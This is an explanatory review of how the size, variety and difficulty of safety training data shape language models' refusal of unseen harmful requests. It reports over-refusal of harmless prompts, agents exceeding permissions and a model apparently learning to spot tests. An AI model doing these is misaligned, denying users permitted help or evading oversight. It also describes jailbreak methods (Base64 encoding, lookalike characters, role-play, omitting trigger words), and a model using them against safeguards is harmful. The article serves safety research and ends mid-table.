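# How the number, variety and difficulty of safety training examples affect generalization to new harms

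## Corrective safety data and what it means for it to generalize

Corrective safety data is training data that developers use to fix unsafe behaviour in a language model. A typical example pairs a harmful prompt with a safe response, often a refusal. Developers write or collect these examples when testers or users find a failure. These examples can't cover every harmful request users will send, so their value depends on how the model responds to requests it wasn't trained on. The training generalizes if the model responds safely to those requests too. Researchers have studied how generalization changes with the number of examples, their variety, and how hard the harmful prompts are for the model to refuse.

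### Where safety examples enter training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text) by training on trillions of them. Most of its knowledge and skill come from this stage. A pretrained model continues text, but it has not yet been trained to answer requests or refuse them.

In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers show the model prompts with good responses and adjust its weights until it gives those responses a high probability. For a prompt x and a target response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimizes the average of −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains in its background that the dataset combines general examples with safety examples, which pair toxic prompts with refusals, and that the same formula covers both.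 The formula has no term for harm, so training makes refusals more likely after the toxic prompts regardless of which feature of those prompts triggers them.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early open set of this kind. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an earlier model, had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers (mostly refusals), and reviewed the answers by hand. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these question-answer pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions.

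Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it needs no separate reward model. A safety example at this stage is a harmful prompt with a refusal as the better answer and compliance as the worse one.

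Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic scorer grades them. OpenAI's version in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) cuts the reward for an unsafe answer according to its severity, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models in production.

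Safety examples make up a small share of this training data. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists 89,642 safety prompts among the 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples for the smaller reasoning model, about 4%. Preference training used 11,881 safety prompts out of 200,000, about 6%. The reinforcement learning mix has categories for instruction following, mathematics, coding and chat, but none for safety.

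Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured that model after each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose after DPO, then fell to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. On a second set, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 13.8% and ended at 15.3%. The first large drop can't be attributed entirely to the safety pairs, because the same stage taught the model to answer questions at all.

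Safety scores can also change a lot without new safety examples. When the Olmo developers ran reinforcement learning on their larger model for longer, the share of disguised harmful requests it resisted rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. The training mix may have included some safety material, because some of its chat prompts came from Tülu 3, an older training set that contained such material. A before-and-after comparison of finished models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of corrective data. Experimenters need to compare two models that differ in that data and little else.

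### Number, variety and difficulty

Number is the count of examples, and variety is how much they differ from one another. Adversarial difficulty is how likely the uncorrected model is to respond unsafely to a prompt. It depends on both the prompt and the model, because a trick that works on one model may fail on another.

The number, variety and difficulty of training examples are separate properties. For example, a thousand rewordings of one openly harmful question are neither varied nor hard, while a thousand role-play prompts that all succeed against the model are hard but narrow. In practice, the properties tend to increase together. A team that doubles its dataset usually adds new topics, and a search for attacks that work yields hard prompts by design. Even the series from 100 to 2,000 examples by Bianchi and colleagues, which appears to change only the number, also increases variety,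 because a larger random sample from a mixed pool covers more of the pool.

Variety has several dimensions of its own:

- the harm category (fraud, weapons, harassment)
- the wording
- the tactic, meaning the method of disguise or persuasion
- the language
- the format, such as plain prose, a table, code or an encoding
- the length of the conversation
- whether the model is chatting or using tools

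A dataset can vary widely on one of these and not at all on another. For example, a dataset with forty harm categories, all in one-message English chats, doesn't vary the last four. Tool use alone can greatly change how often a model refuses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside chemistry agents, which are programs that connect a model to scientific software. Under an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time on its own but only 6% or 8% inside the two agents. The older GPT-5.2 refused 10% of the time on its own and 40% inside one of the agents, so tool use can raise or lower refusal rates.

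### A ladder of tests

Researchers test generalization on prompts held out of training, but these can still resemble the training prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which developers trained a small model on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of direct and disguised requests, and tested it on the same collection's evaluation set. The test prompts were therefore new to the model but similar in kind to those it had trained on. Ettinger and colleagues call four of their safety benchmarks "unseen" because nobody consulted them during development. This protects against tuning the model to the benchmarks, but the benchmarks may still closely resemble the training data.

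It helps to sort tests by what has changed since training, roughly from near to far:

1. New wording. The harm and the approach are familiar and the sentence is fresh.
2. New harm category. Training covered fraud and weapons, and the test asks, just as openly, for help with stalking.
3. New tactic. The model has learned to refuse harmful role-play, and the test dresses the request up as something else.
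4. New format. The request arrives in a rare language, in an encoding, or inside a file that an agent opens.
5. New kind of failure. The prompt may be innocent and the fault lies in the response, as when a model claims that a failed tool call succeeded.

The order is only approximate. If a model has trained on fifty tactics and two harm categories, a fifty-first tactic may well be closer to its training data than a third category.

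Passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass the next, because each test leaves something unchanged that the model may be relying on. Reworded requests usually keep the topic's vocabulary. Requests from a new category change the vocabulary but are still direct, and a new tactic changes that too. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a model trained only on direct requests did best of the models compared on direct requests but improved only slightly on disguised ones. The largest change is to a new kind of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) withheld seven kinds of failure from the training of a guard model (a separate classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe). It caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind and an average of about 31% across the seven withheld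 kinds.

Success on the training examples is even weaker evidence of generalization. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), student models imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the tasks they trained on, but the safe behaviour transferred to new tasks much less well than the unsafe behaviour.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), however, found that safety training did generalize in agents that could profit by exceeding their permissions. Training reduced these violations when the tasks, documents, tools, or wording of the permission were new, and when a separate limit for each account replaced a single overall limit. These changes all keep the meaning of permission roughly constant, so they belong on the lower rungs.

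*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) is a more direct challenge. After models were trained on medical questions, their rates of unsafe answers about medicine and DIY, once rescaled, fell on a single line across models and training set-ups (R² = 0.97). Researchers who have already measured such a line can use the rate on medicine to predict the rate on DIY. But the slope varied with which layers the training changed, so a low rate on medicine doesn't give the rate on DIY unless someone has tested DIY at least once.

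### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization is the standard name for the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. The term comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining uses far more text than safety training does, and the text is far more varied, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training never touched. When a request draws on one of these abilities, the model answers competently but without caution.

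Their clearest case was Base64, a scheme that encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of the test requests when they were encoded, compared with 3% in plain text. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from the attack only because it mostly failed to understand the encoding. Wei and colleagues argued from this that scale can widen the gap, since safety training has to cover each new ability, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect ("safety-capability parity").

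They also found that every role-play attack failed on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Yet for each of 32 harmful prompts, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded using another tactic.

The models date from early 2023, and the explanation was a hypothesis that outsiders could check only indirectly, because neither company had published its safety data. It also doesn't account for every jailbreak. Wei and colleagues described a second cause, competing objectives, where an attack exploits a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. They attributed this conflict to the training objective, so safety data that covers more kinds of input may be less effective against these attacks.

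### Two hypotheses about what a model learns

Mismatched generalization describes a gap in what safety training covers, but it doesn't explain what the model learns from the cases that are covered. One hypothesis is that corrective data teaches a concept of harm, so the model recognizes what makes a request harmful and refuses for that reason. The other is that the model learns only a set of specific cases and refuses whatever resembles a prompt it learned to refuse.

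In a hypothetical case, a developer corrects a model with 300 plain English questions about burglary, all containing words such as "break", "lock" or "burgle" and all paired with a refusal. The developer then tests the model with three prompts. The first asks how to get into the neighbours' house while they are away and carry off the television. The second comes from someone who has lost a key and wants to break the lock on their own shed. The third is one of the training questions, written in an encoding that the model can read but that never appeared in its safety data.

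| Test prompt | If the model learned a concept of harm | If the model learned a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded harmful request | Refuses | Answers, because the familiar words are missing |
| Harmless lookalike | Helps | Refuses, because "break" and "lock" are there |
| Same request, unfamiliar format | Refuses | Answers, because nothing matches |

In practice, the results can be ambiguous. A lookup can be fuzzy, so a model would refuse a rewording that keeps the word "burgle" whether it relies on a lookup or has the concept, and the developer couldn't tell which. A model might also have the concept but fail to apply it to encoded text. Or it might refuse an encoded request simply because it has learned to treat odd-looking text as a bad sign. To rule that out, the developer has to check whether the model also refuses a harmless request in the same encoding.

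*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on four open models by replacing letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on matching themes. With the characters swapped, it refused 99% of both. These results fit neither a clean concept of harm, which would still separate the two kinds of request after the swap, nor a crude word lookup, which would have separated them poorly in plain text because their themes matched. Later experiments test more directly which hypothesis is closer.

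### Measuring both kinds of error

Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful response, so lower is safer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues saw it in models trained on too many safety examples, which refused questions like how to kill weeds. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so judging a model by either measure alone can be misleading.

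In the experiment with swapped characters, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. Judged on the harmful requests alone, it would have ranked below Llama. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. It was 0.61 for Qwen and zero for Llama.

An average safety score can hide the same fault. K2-V2 70B, one of the models Ettinger and colleagues compared with their own, withstood 99.6% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test but answered only 5.7% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. It still had the highest safety average in the comparison, because the harmless prompts determined only half the score on one of the six tests.

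A high refusal rate does not show good judgement either. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein-design tasks in sets of three that differed only in the target protein, which ranged from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Some developers now report on both harmless responses to harmful requests and refusals of benign ones, as Anthropic does in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

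Attack success and refusal rates for harmful requests do not add up to 100%, because a response can fall short of harmful help without refusing, for instance by being incomplete or technically wrong. DrugAgent, one of the science agents, had an attack success rate of 1.3% and a refusal rate of only 8.7%. Wei and colleagues allowed for this by sorting responses into refusals, on-topic answers, and unclear cases, such as when a model had misunderstood the question.

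## What theory predicts about failures that training did not cover

A developer who has trained a model on every known failure still needs to know how often new ones will turn up. They can estimate this from their log of failures, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and which Good published in 1953. Ecologists also use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a species they haven't recorded.

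### The Good–Turing estimate

Sort the logged failures into types and count the types that appear exactly once (N₁). Dividing by the total number of failures (N) gives the estimate:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

If a log of 1,000 failures contains 40 types that appear only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 40 / 1,000, or 4%. This is because a failure picked at random from the log has a 4% chance of being the only one of its type. If that failure had come last, its type would have been new. The next failure should be of a new type about as often, if it comes from the same source as the others.

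The 4% is a share of failures, not of requests. If the model fails on one request in 500, a new type of failure appears about once in 12,500 requests.

One example may not be enough to correct a type of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to cases a system has seen too few times to handle reliably. The chance that the next failure belongs to a type seen exactly once is about 2N₂ / N, where N₂ is the number of types seen twice. If 25 types appear twice, this adds 5% to the 4% for unseen types, so 9% of future failures would be of types with one example or none.

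The formula does not depend on what the model learns. In effect, it predicts what would happen under the lookup hypothesis. A model that stopped every type of failure in its training data, but learned nothing about other types, would still fail at 4% of its old rate. A model that had learned a concept of harm would do better. A model could also do worse, because safety tuning can suppress a failure without eliminating it, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

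The estimate is also less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, for N failures, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln 80 / N) with 95% probability. For 1,000 failures this comes to 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be 20%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 failures. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of failure types.

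Small probabilities are harder still to estimate, because an estimate that may be off by one percentage point can't distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a new proof that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every possible distribution. The Good–Turing estimator's relative error does shrink to zero when the rare types follow a power law, which is also the case where new failures keep appearing for longest.

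### Long tails

Under a power law, the probability of the j-th most common type is roughly proportional to j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1. A larger α means a heavier tail of rare types. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the number of types seen once after n failures grows in proportion to n^α. The Good–Turing estimate therefore falls only as n^(α−1). With the same starting log of 1,000 failures, the figures would be as follows.

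| Failures logged | Types seen once (α = 0.5) | Estimate (α = 0.5) | Types seen once (α = 0.8) | Estimate (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 40 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 121 | 3.0% |
| 16,000 | 160 | 1% | 368 | 2.3% |
| 64,000 | 320 | 0.5% | 1,114 | 1.7% |

Halving the estimate takes four times as many failures when α is 0.5, and 32 times as many when it is 0.8.

Software testing poses a milder version of this problem. A bug that each random test triggers with probability E survives t tests with probability of about e^(−Et), so the chance of missing any single bug falls exponentially. But a large program has bugs of very different frequencies, and the rare ones remain after the common ones have been fixed. Brady, Anderson and Ball show in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that the failure rate of the whole program then falls only in proportion to 1/t, even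 if programmers fix every bug they find. This matches an earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore takes ten times as much testing, whereas with a power-law tail at α = 0.5 it would take a hundred times as much.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) drew repeatedly from about 5,000 recorded coding sessions by AI agents, after grouping the failures into 538 types. The chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure began at around 15%, which is the failure rate, since at first every failure is new. It fell slowly to below 10% as they drew more sessions. Their method gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify a chance below 10%.

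The estimate depends on what counts as a new type of failure. A developer who counts all role-play jailbreaks as one type will find fewer types that appear only once, and so get a lower estimate from the same log, than one who splits them into fifty. Li and colleagues suggest a practical rule for developers who fix failures as they go: a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. Their bound also does not account for severity. No amount of sampling can bound the expected damage from a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample but severe enough to matter.

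### Random failures and chosen ones

All these calculations assume that future inputs come from the same source as the logged ones, or at least that the developer knows how the two differ. Red-teaming logs usually violate this assumption because testers look for failures. Finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't show how often the model fails in use.

Automated searches have the same limitation. *STADS* (2018) applies species estimates to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with generated inputs to find bugs. The estimated chance of a new discovery usefully indicated the remaining risk, but only for further runs of similar length with the same fuzzer, program and starting inputs. The fuzzer also adapted its strategy during each run, which distorted the estimates considerably at first and less later on. An automated search for jailbreaks can likewise stop finding new ones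 because it has exhausted its own methods, even though a different search would still find many. Brady and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary software testing, where a team reaches diminishing returns and hands the program to another tester, who soon finds important bugs.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose their inputs. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with far greater resources finds 100,000 in the same year, but there is only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

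By the same arithmetic, a model whose uncovered failures occur once in 12,500 ordinary requests would produce 0.08 of them, on average, in a thousand such requests. An attacker who has found one uncovered jailbreak that works every time can produce a thousand failures with a thousand requests, and can tell other people how to do it. The risk from ordinary use therefore depends on the total probability of all uncovered failures, while the risk from an attacker depends on the success rate of the best uncovered method. Training on more types steadily reduces the total but may not lower the best method's success rate. The early Claude model that Wei and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since it resisted role-play but not other tactics.

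Anderson assumes in his calculation that each bug needs its own fix. But he notes that if half of the security bugs are stack overflows (a common memory error), a new compiler might remove them all at once. The equivalent for a language model is a correction that generalizes, so the question is how much data such a correction requires.

### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, answered a version of this question for a simple mathematical model. Each data point has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classes are spherical Gaussians centred on θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The learner uses labelled points to classify new ones. The signal in each coordinate is about 1, and the noise can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

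One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels across thousands of coordinates while the signal adds up.

Suppose an attacker can move every coordinate of a new point by up to ε. The attacker pushes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, including the part of the weight that is noise, so the small pushes also add up. Averaging more examples defends against this by shrinking the noise. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. With too few examples, the estimate of θ is so uncertain that a single fixed shift makes the two classes indistinguishable to the learner, and accuracy under attack drops to about 50%.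 For a fixed ε, robust accuracy therefore requires roughly √d times as much data as ordinary accuracy. With 10,000 coordinates, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

Image classifiers showed a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained against attacks resisted nearly all of them on its training images. On new images, it classified 87% correctly without an attack and 47% with one.

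Knowing the structure of the data can remove the need for extra examples entirely. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest of these values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust accuracy. Without rounding, a linear classifier still needs far more data. A suitable rule can thus replace many examples, and a concept of harm would do the same for a safety-trained model.

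The result applies to language only by analogy. The attacker it assumes makes a small numerical change that doesn't alter the correct answer, whereas a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt, and there is no agreed measure of how far apart two prompts are. The lower bound also assumes a learner that starts with no knowledge of θ. Schmidt and colleagues note that prior knowledge could avoid the bound, and a pretrained language model has a lot of prior knowledge about harm. So there is no reason to expect a factor of √d in safety training. Still, the result suggests by analogy that enough data for good results on ordinary harmful requests may be far too little against someone searching for exceptions.

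### The edge-case argument for breadth

If adding more examples of the same kind improves robustness only slowly, a developer can try to choose better examples. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes two ways to do this, using the example of a network that learns to recognize forks.

If a network is trained on pictures of forks with three to five tines, a new fork of similar design is an easy test. A fork with two or six tines is harder, even if its material and the lighting are familiar, because the number of tines helps determine whether the object is a fork at all. Developers can fix this by adding such edge cases to the training set, once they have decided the right answer for each. Lighting and surface pattern don't affect the right answer, so developers can vary them widely until the network stops relying on them.

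In the earlier burglary example, the edge cases would include an owner locked out of their own shed and a burglar who avoids the word "burgle". These cases show the model which differences between requests change the right answer, while translated or longer versions of the same requests show it which differences don't. A dataset can have plenty of one kind of variety and lack the other. For example, a thousand translations of one burglary question don't teach the model to help the locked-out owner.

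The post is about larger decisions, such as whether an AI system should help copy itself out of its developer's control, and it offers a proposal but no experiment. Commenters raised several good objections. One asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions of text, which has no natural counterpart to the number of tines, and the writer replied that nobody knows. This objection is weaker for features that developers already know about, since they can safely assume that translating a request into Welsh doesn't make it harmless, but much stronger for tactics that nobody has thought of yet. However many tactics researchers mined for WildJailbreak, they can't tell from those tactics which dimensions all of them have in common.

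The same reader doubted that training examples could ever cover the whole space. If the seven dimensions of variety listed earlier had ten settings each, there would be ten million combinations, and 100,000 examples would cover at most 1% of them. Adding new kinds of examples to a dataset of fixed size also leaves room for fewer of the existing kinds.

Another objection is that unusual scenarios may mostly make the model better at noticing tests, which commenters believed had happened when Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The writer accepted that this attempt seemed to have backfired and suggested that more varied contexts might help. A discussion thread is weak evidence of what Anthropic did, but the mechanism is plausible. If all the difficult examples look artificial, a model can fit them perfectly by learning to behave well when a situation looks artificial.

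A commenter asked why a developer with a process that reliably produces good answers to novel cases wouldn't use that process directly. The reply was that training is cheaper than running the process every time, and that a capable model may ignore a prompt more easily than its training. That is a fair defence of training, but somebody or something still has to judge the edge cases correctly first.

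### When coverage can replace a concept

A model can handle new cases without having learned the underlying concept if they combine features of covered cases or closely resemble them. The ten million combinations above are built from only 70 separate settings. If a model decodes an encoded request and then judges the content as it would in plain text, it can handle fraud in an encoding after seeing fraud in plain text and burglary in the encoding. Studies that withhold whole kinds of failure from training test whether models combine their training in this way. Coverage of a similar case helps only if the right answer is the same in the new one. Similar wording doesn't guarantee this, as the shed owner example shows.

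More training examples cannot make up for a missing concept when a new case depends on a distinction that is absent from the training data. Suppose every harmful example is a burglary request containing the word "break", and no harmless example contains that word. The data then fit two rules equally well, one that refuses burglary requests and one that refuses any request containing "break". Both rules would still fit if the number of such examples grew from 300 to 300,000. If the model learned the second rule, an attacker could get help with a burglary by leaving out the word.

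## Experiments on how many safety examples are needed

The theory doesn't predict how many examples a correction needs. Researchers have tried to find out by training copies of the same model on different amounts of safety data. Some report large gains from a few hundred examples, while others find that attack success rates are still falling at 60,000 examples. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how long the experiments train on each example, how good the safe responses are, and how much safety training the model already had.

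### From 100 to 2,000 examples

Bianchi and colleagues started with LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, three pretrained models without safety training. They fine-tuned each one on the mix of general instructions and safety examples described earlier, varying the number of safety examples in six steps from 100 to 2,000. For these experiments, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite the harmful questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. Even 2,000 safety examples made the training set only 10% larger, so longer training is unlikely to explain the results.

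Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness of its responses, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered it substantially. Scores from both a model trained on people's ratings of harm and OpenAI's moderation tool showed this pattern. Results were similar for the other two models. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

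Models trained on more safety examples also refused more harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless questions of this kind.

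They also compared harmful prompts written as questions, as instructions, and as an even mix of the two. Models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on instructions or on the mix. This is the easiest kind of generalization test, because the wording changed slightly and the harms stayed the same. A developer who knew only that the dataset contained 2,000 examples couldn't have predicted the difference.

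Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to be able to jailbreak their models. They also didn't establish whether larger models need more examples or fewer. Their figure of 500 to 1,000 examples therefore applies to openly harmful requests and to small models from 2023.

### Small doses against jailbreaks

Later experiments added jailbreaks to the tests. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to briefly summarize the answer they would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The idea is that a disguised harmful request is easier to recognize from the answer it would produce than from the prompt. Their dataset, ReSA, has 80,426 examples of this procedure, 56% of which involve harmless requests.

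To test the effect of dataset size, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. They report that 500 examples gave results comparable to the full set. However, the small subsets had an advantage because the model went through them 15 times, compared with twice for the full set.

The tests for the subsets were also fairly easy. They consisted of direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, two of which had also supplied training data. One of those two was PAIR, in which an attacking language model keeps revising a prompt until it works. Cao and colleagues tested the models trained on subsets with PAIR prompts that had worked against a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Such prompts succeeded 16% of the time against the model trained on the full set, but PAIR succeeded 28% of the time when it could revise its prompts against that model directly. Cao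 and colleagues did not run this harder test on the models trained on small subsets. The third jailbreak, DeepInception, was not in the training data, but a model trained on ordinary WildJailbreak answers already resisted it 95% of the time, so it can't distinguish good training sets from mediocre ones.

Preference training gave very different results. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset labelled for safety. They compared the original pairs with a filtered subset of 5,406 in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer. They tested the model with a jailbreak designed to stop it from using its usual forms of refusal, which succeeded 34.9% of the time before training. The numbers of weight updates below are calculated from the paper's settings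 of two passes through the data in batches of 256.

| Preference pairs | Weight updates (approx.) | Attack success, original pairs | Attack success, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (original) or 5,406 (filtered) | 40 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 160 | 16.3% | – |
| 63,094 | 490 | 9.9% | – |

With the original pairs, the attack success rate was still falling at the largest dataset size. Yet training on 5,406 filtered pairs lowered it far more than training on all 63,094 original pairs, so most of the originals contributed little. Some may contain two safe answers or two unsafe ones, and the model can't learn the difference between safe and unsafe answers from such a pair.

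The 0.3% attack success rate may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, because after training on the filtered pairs, the model also refused 69% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 48%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same 5,406 pairs cut the attack success rate from 29.7% to zero, while over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. The full series from 100 pairs upwards covers only the small Qwen model and one type of attack, so the curve could have quite a different shape for other models and attacks.

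### Examples and training steps

The table also shows that training on 100 pairs involved only two weight updates. That is very little training whatever the data contain, and it may explain why the 100 pairs had almost no effect. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their larger sets involve more training, and describe the experiment as a test of fixed training recipes rather than of data quantity alone.

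It may therefore be true both that 100 preference pairs are useless after two passes and that 500 ReSA examples are nearly sufficient after 15. None of these experiments varied the number of examples and the number of passes independently, which would separate their effects. An experimenter could instead hold the number of updates constant by repeating the smaller sets more often, but a model that sees the same 100 prompts dozens of times may memorize them.

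### The same number of prompts with better answers

The quality of the responses can matter more than the number of prompts. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a dataset of just 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They started with 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote reasoning and an answer for each prompt, given a written safety policy for the relevant type of harm. GPT-4o gave only 2,368 of the results full marks for safety, use of the policy, and sound reasoning. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and harm categories.

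After training on this set, a 7B reasoning model gave safe responses to 93.3% of harmful requests on average across four tests, up from 45.4%. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the share of safe responses rose from 50.0% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues compared their data with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples that also contain reasoning.

| Safety training data | Average safe responses, 1.5B model | Average safe responses, 7B model |
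|---|---|---|
| None added | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 chosen at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with medium scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with high scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data improved the smaller model by 5.2 points and the larger one by 3.5. Replacing medium-scoring STAR-1 examples with high-scoring ones improved them by 14.3 and 9.4 points without adding examples. However, the high-scoring and medium-scoring sets contain different prompts, so better answers may not be the only cause.

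Another of their experiments, which avoids this problem, kept the 1,000 prompts and final answers but deleted the reasoning. The 7B model's average fell from 93.3% to 79.2%, and the 1.5B model's from 90.3% to 54.1%. Deleting the reasoning helped ordinary chat models, which don't reason before answering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 93.8% with the reasoning and 97.5% without it. The value of a thousand examples depends on whether the responses suit the model, so a curve measured with one kind of response doesn't apply to another.

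The figure of 1,000 also doesn't include the work of choosing the examples. To reproduce the result, a developer would need the half-million prompts or a similar set, a capable model to write the responses, and another to grade them. Most of the effort comes before the final training run.

Training on STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the harmful prompts. After 915 of these were added, two models refused 22% of XSTest's harmless prompts on average, down from 31%, but their average rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The drop in refusals gives some support to the earlier suspicion that a lack of harmless lookalikes contributes to over-refusal, although nearly doubling the dataset removed less than a third of it.

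### Is 63,000 better than 262,000?

One comparison in the ReSA experiments seems to show that training on less data works better than training on more. Cao and colleagues took 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of 262,000 examples, and replaced the original responses with ones in their draft-and-check format. They then compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on these modified examples with the same model trained on all of WildJailbreak.

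The smaller set did better on average, with attacks succeeding 25% of the time rather than 35%, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard. But the two sets contain different kinds of response, so the experiment shows the value of the new format and is little evidence about the effect of size. The smaller set also wasn't better against every attack, although Cao and colleagues say it was. GPTFuzzer, which generates variants of human-written jailbreak templates, succeeded 25% of the time against the model trained on the smaller set and less than 1% of the time against the model trained on the larger set, according to a second automatic judge.

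Another comparison is more useful for studying variety. The full ReSA set adds about 17,000 examples to the 63,000. The added examples were all produced with PAIR, GPTFuzzer or PAP, a persuasion-based attack, and their responses keep the same format. Cao and colleagues tested the model against these three attacks and two others that were not used to produce training data, TAP and ReNeLLM.

| Attack | Used to make the added data? | Attack success, 63,000 examples | Attack success, 80,000 examples |
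|---|---|---|---|
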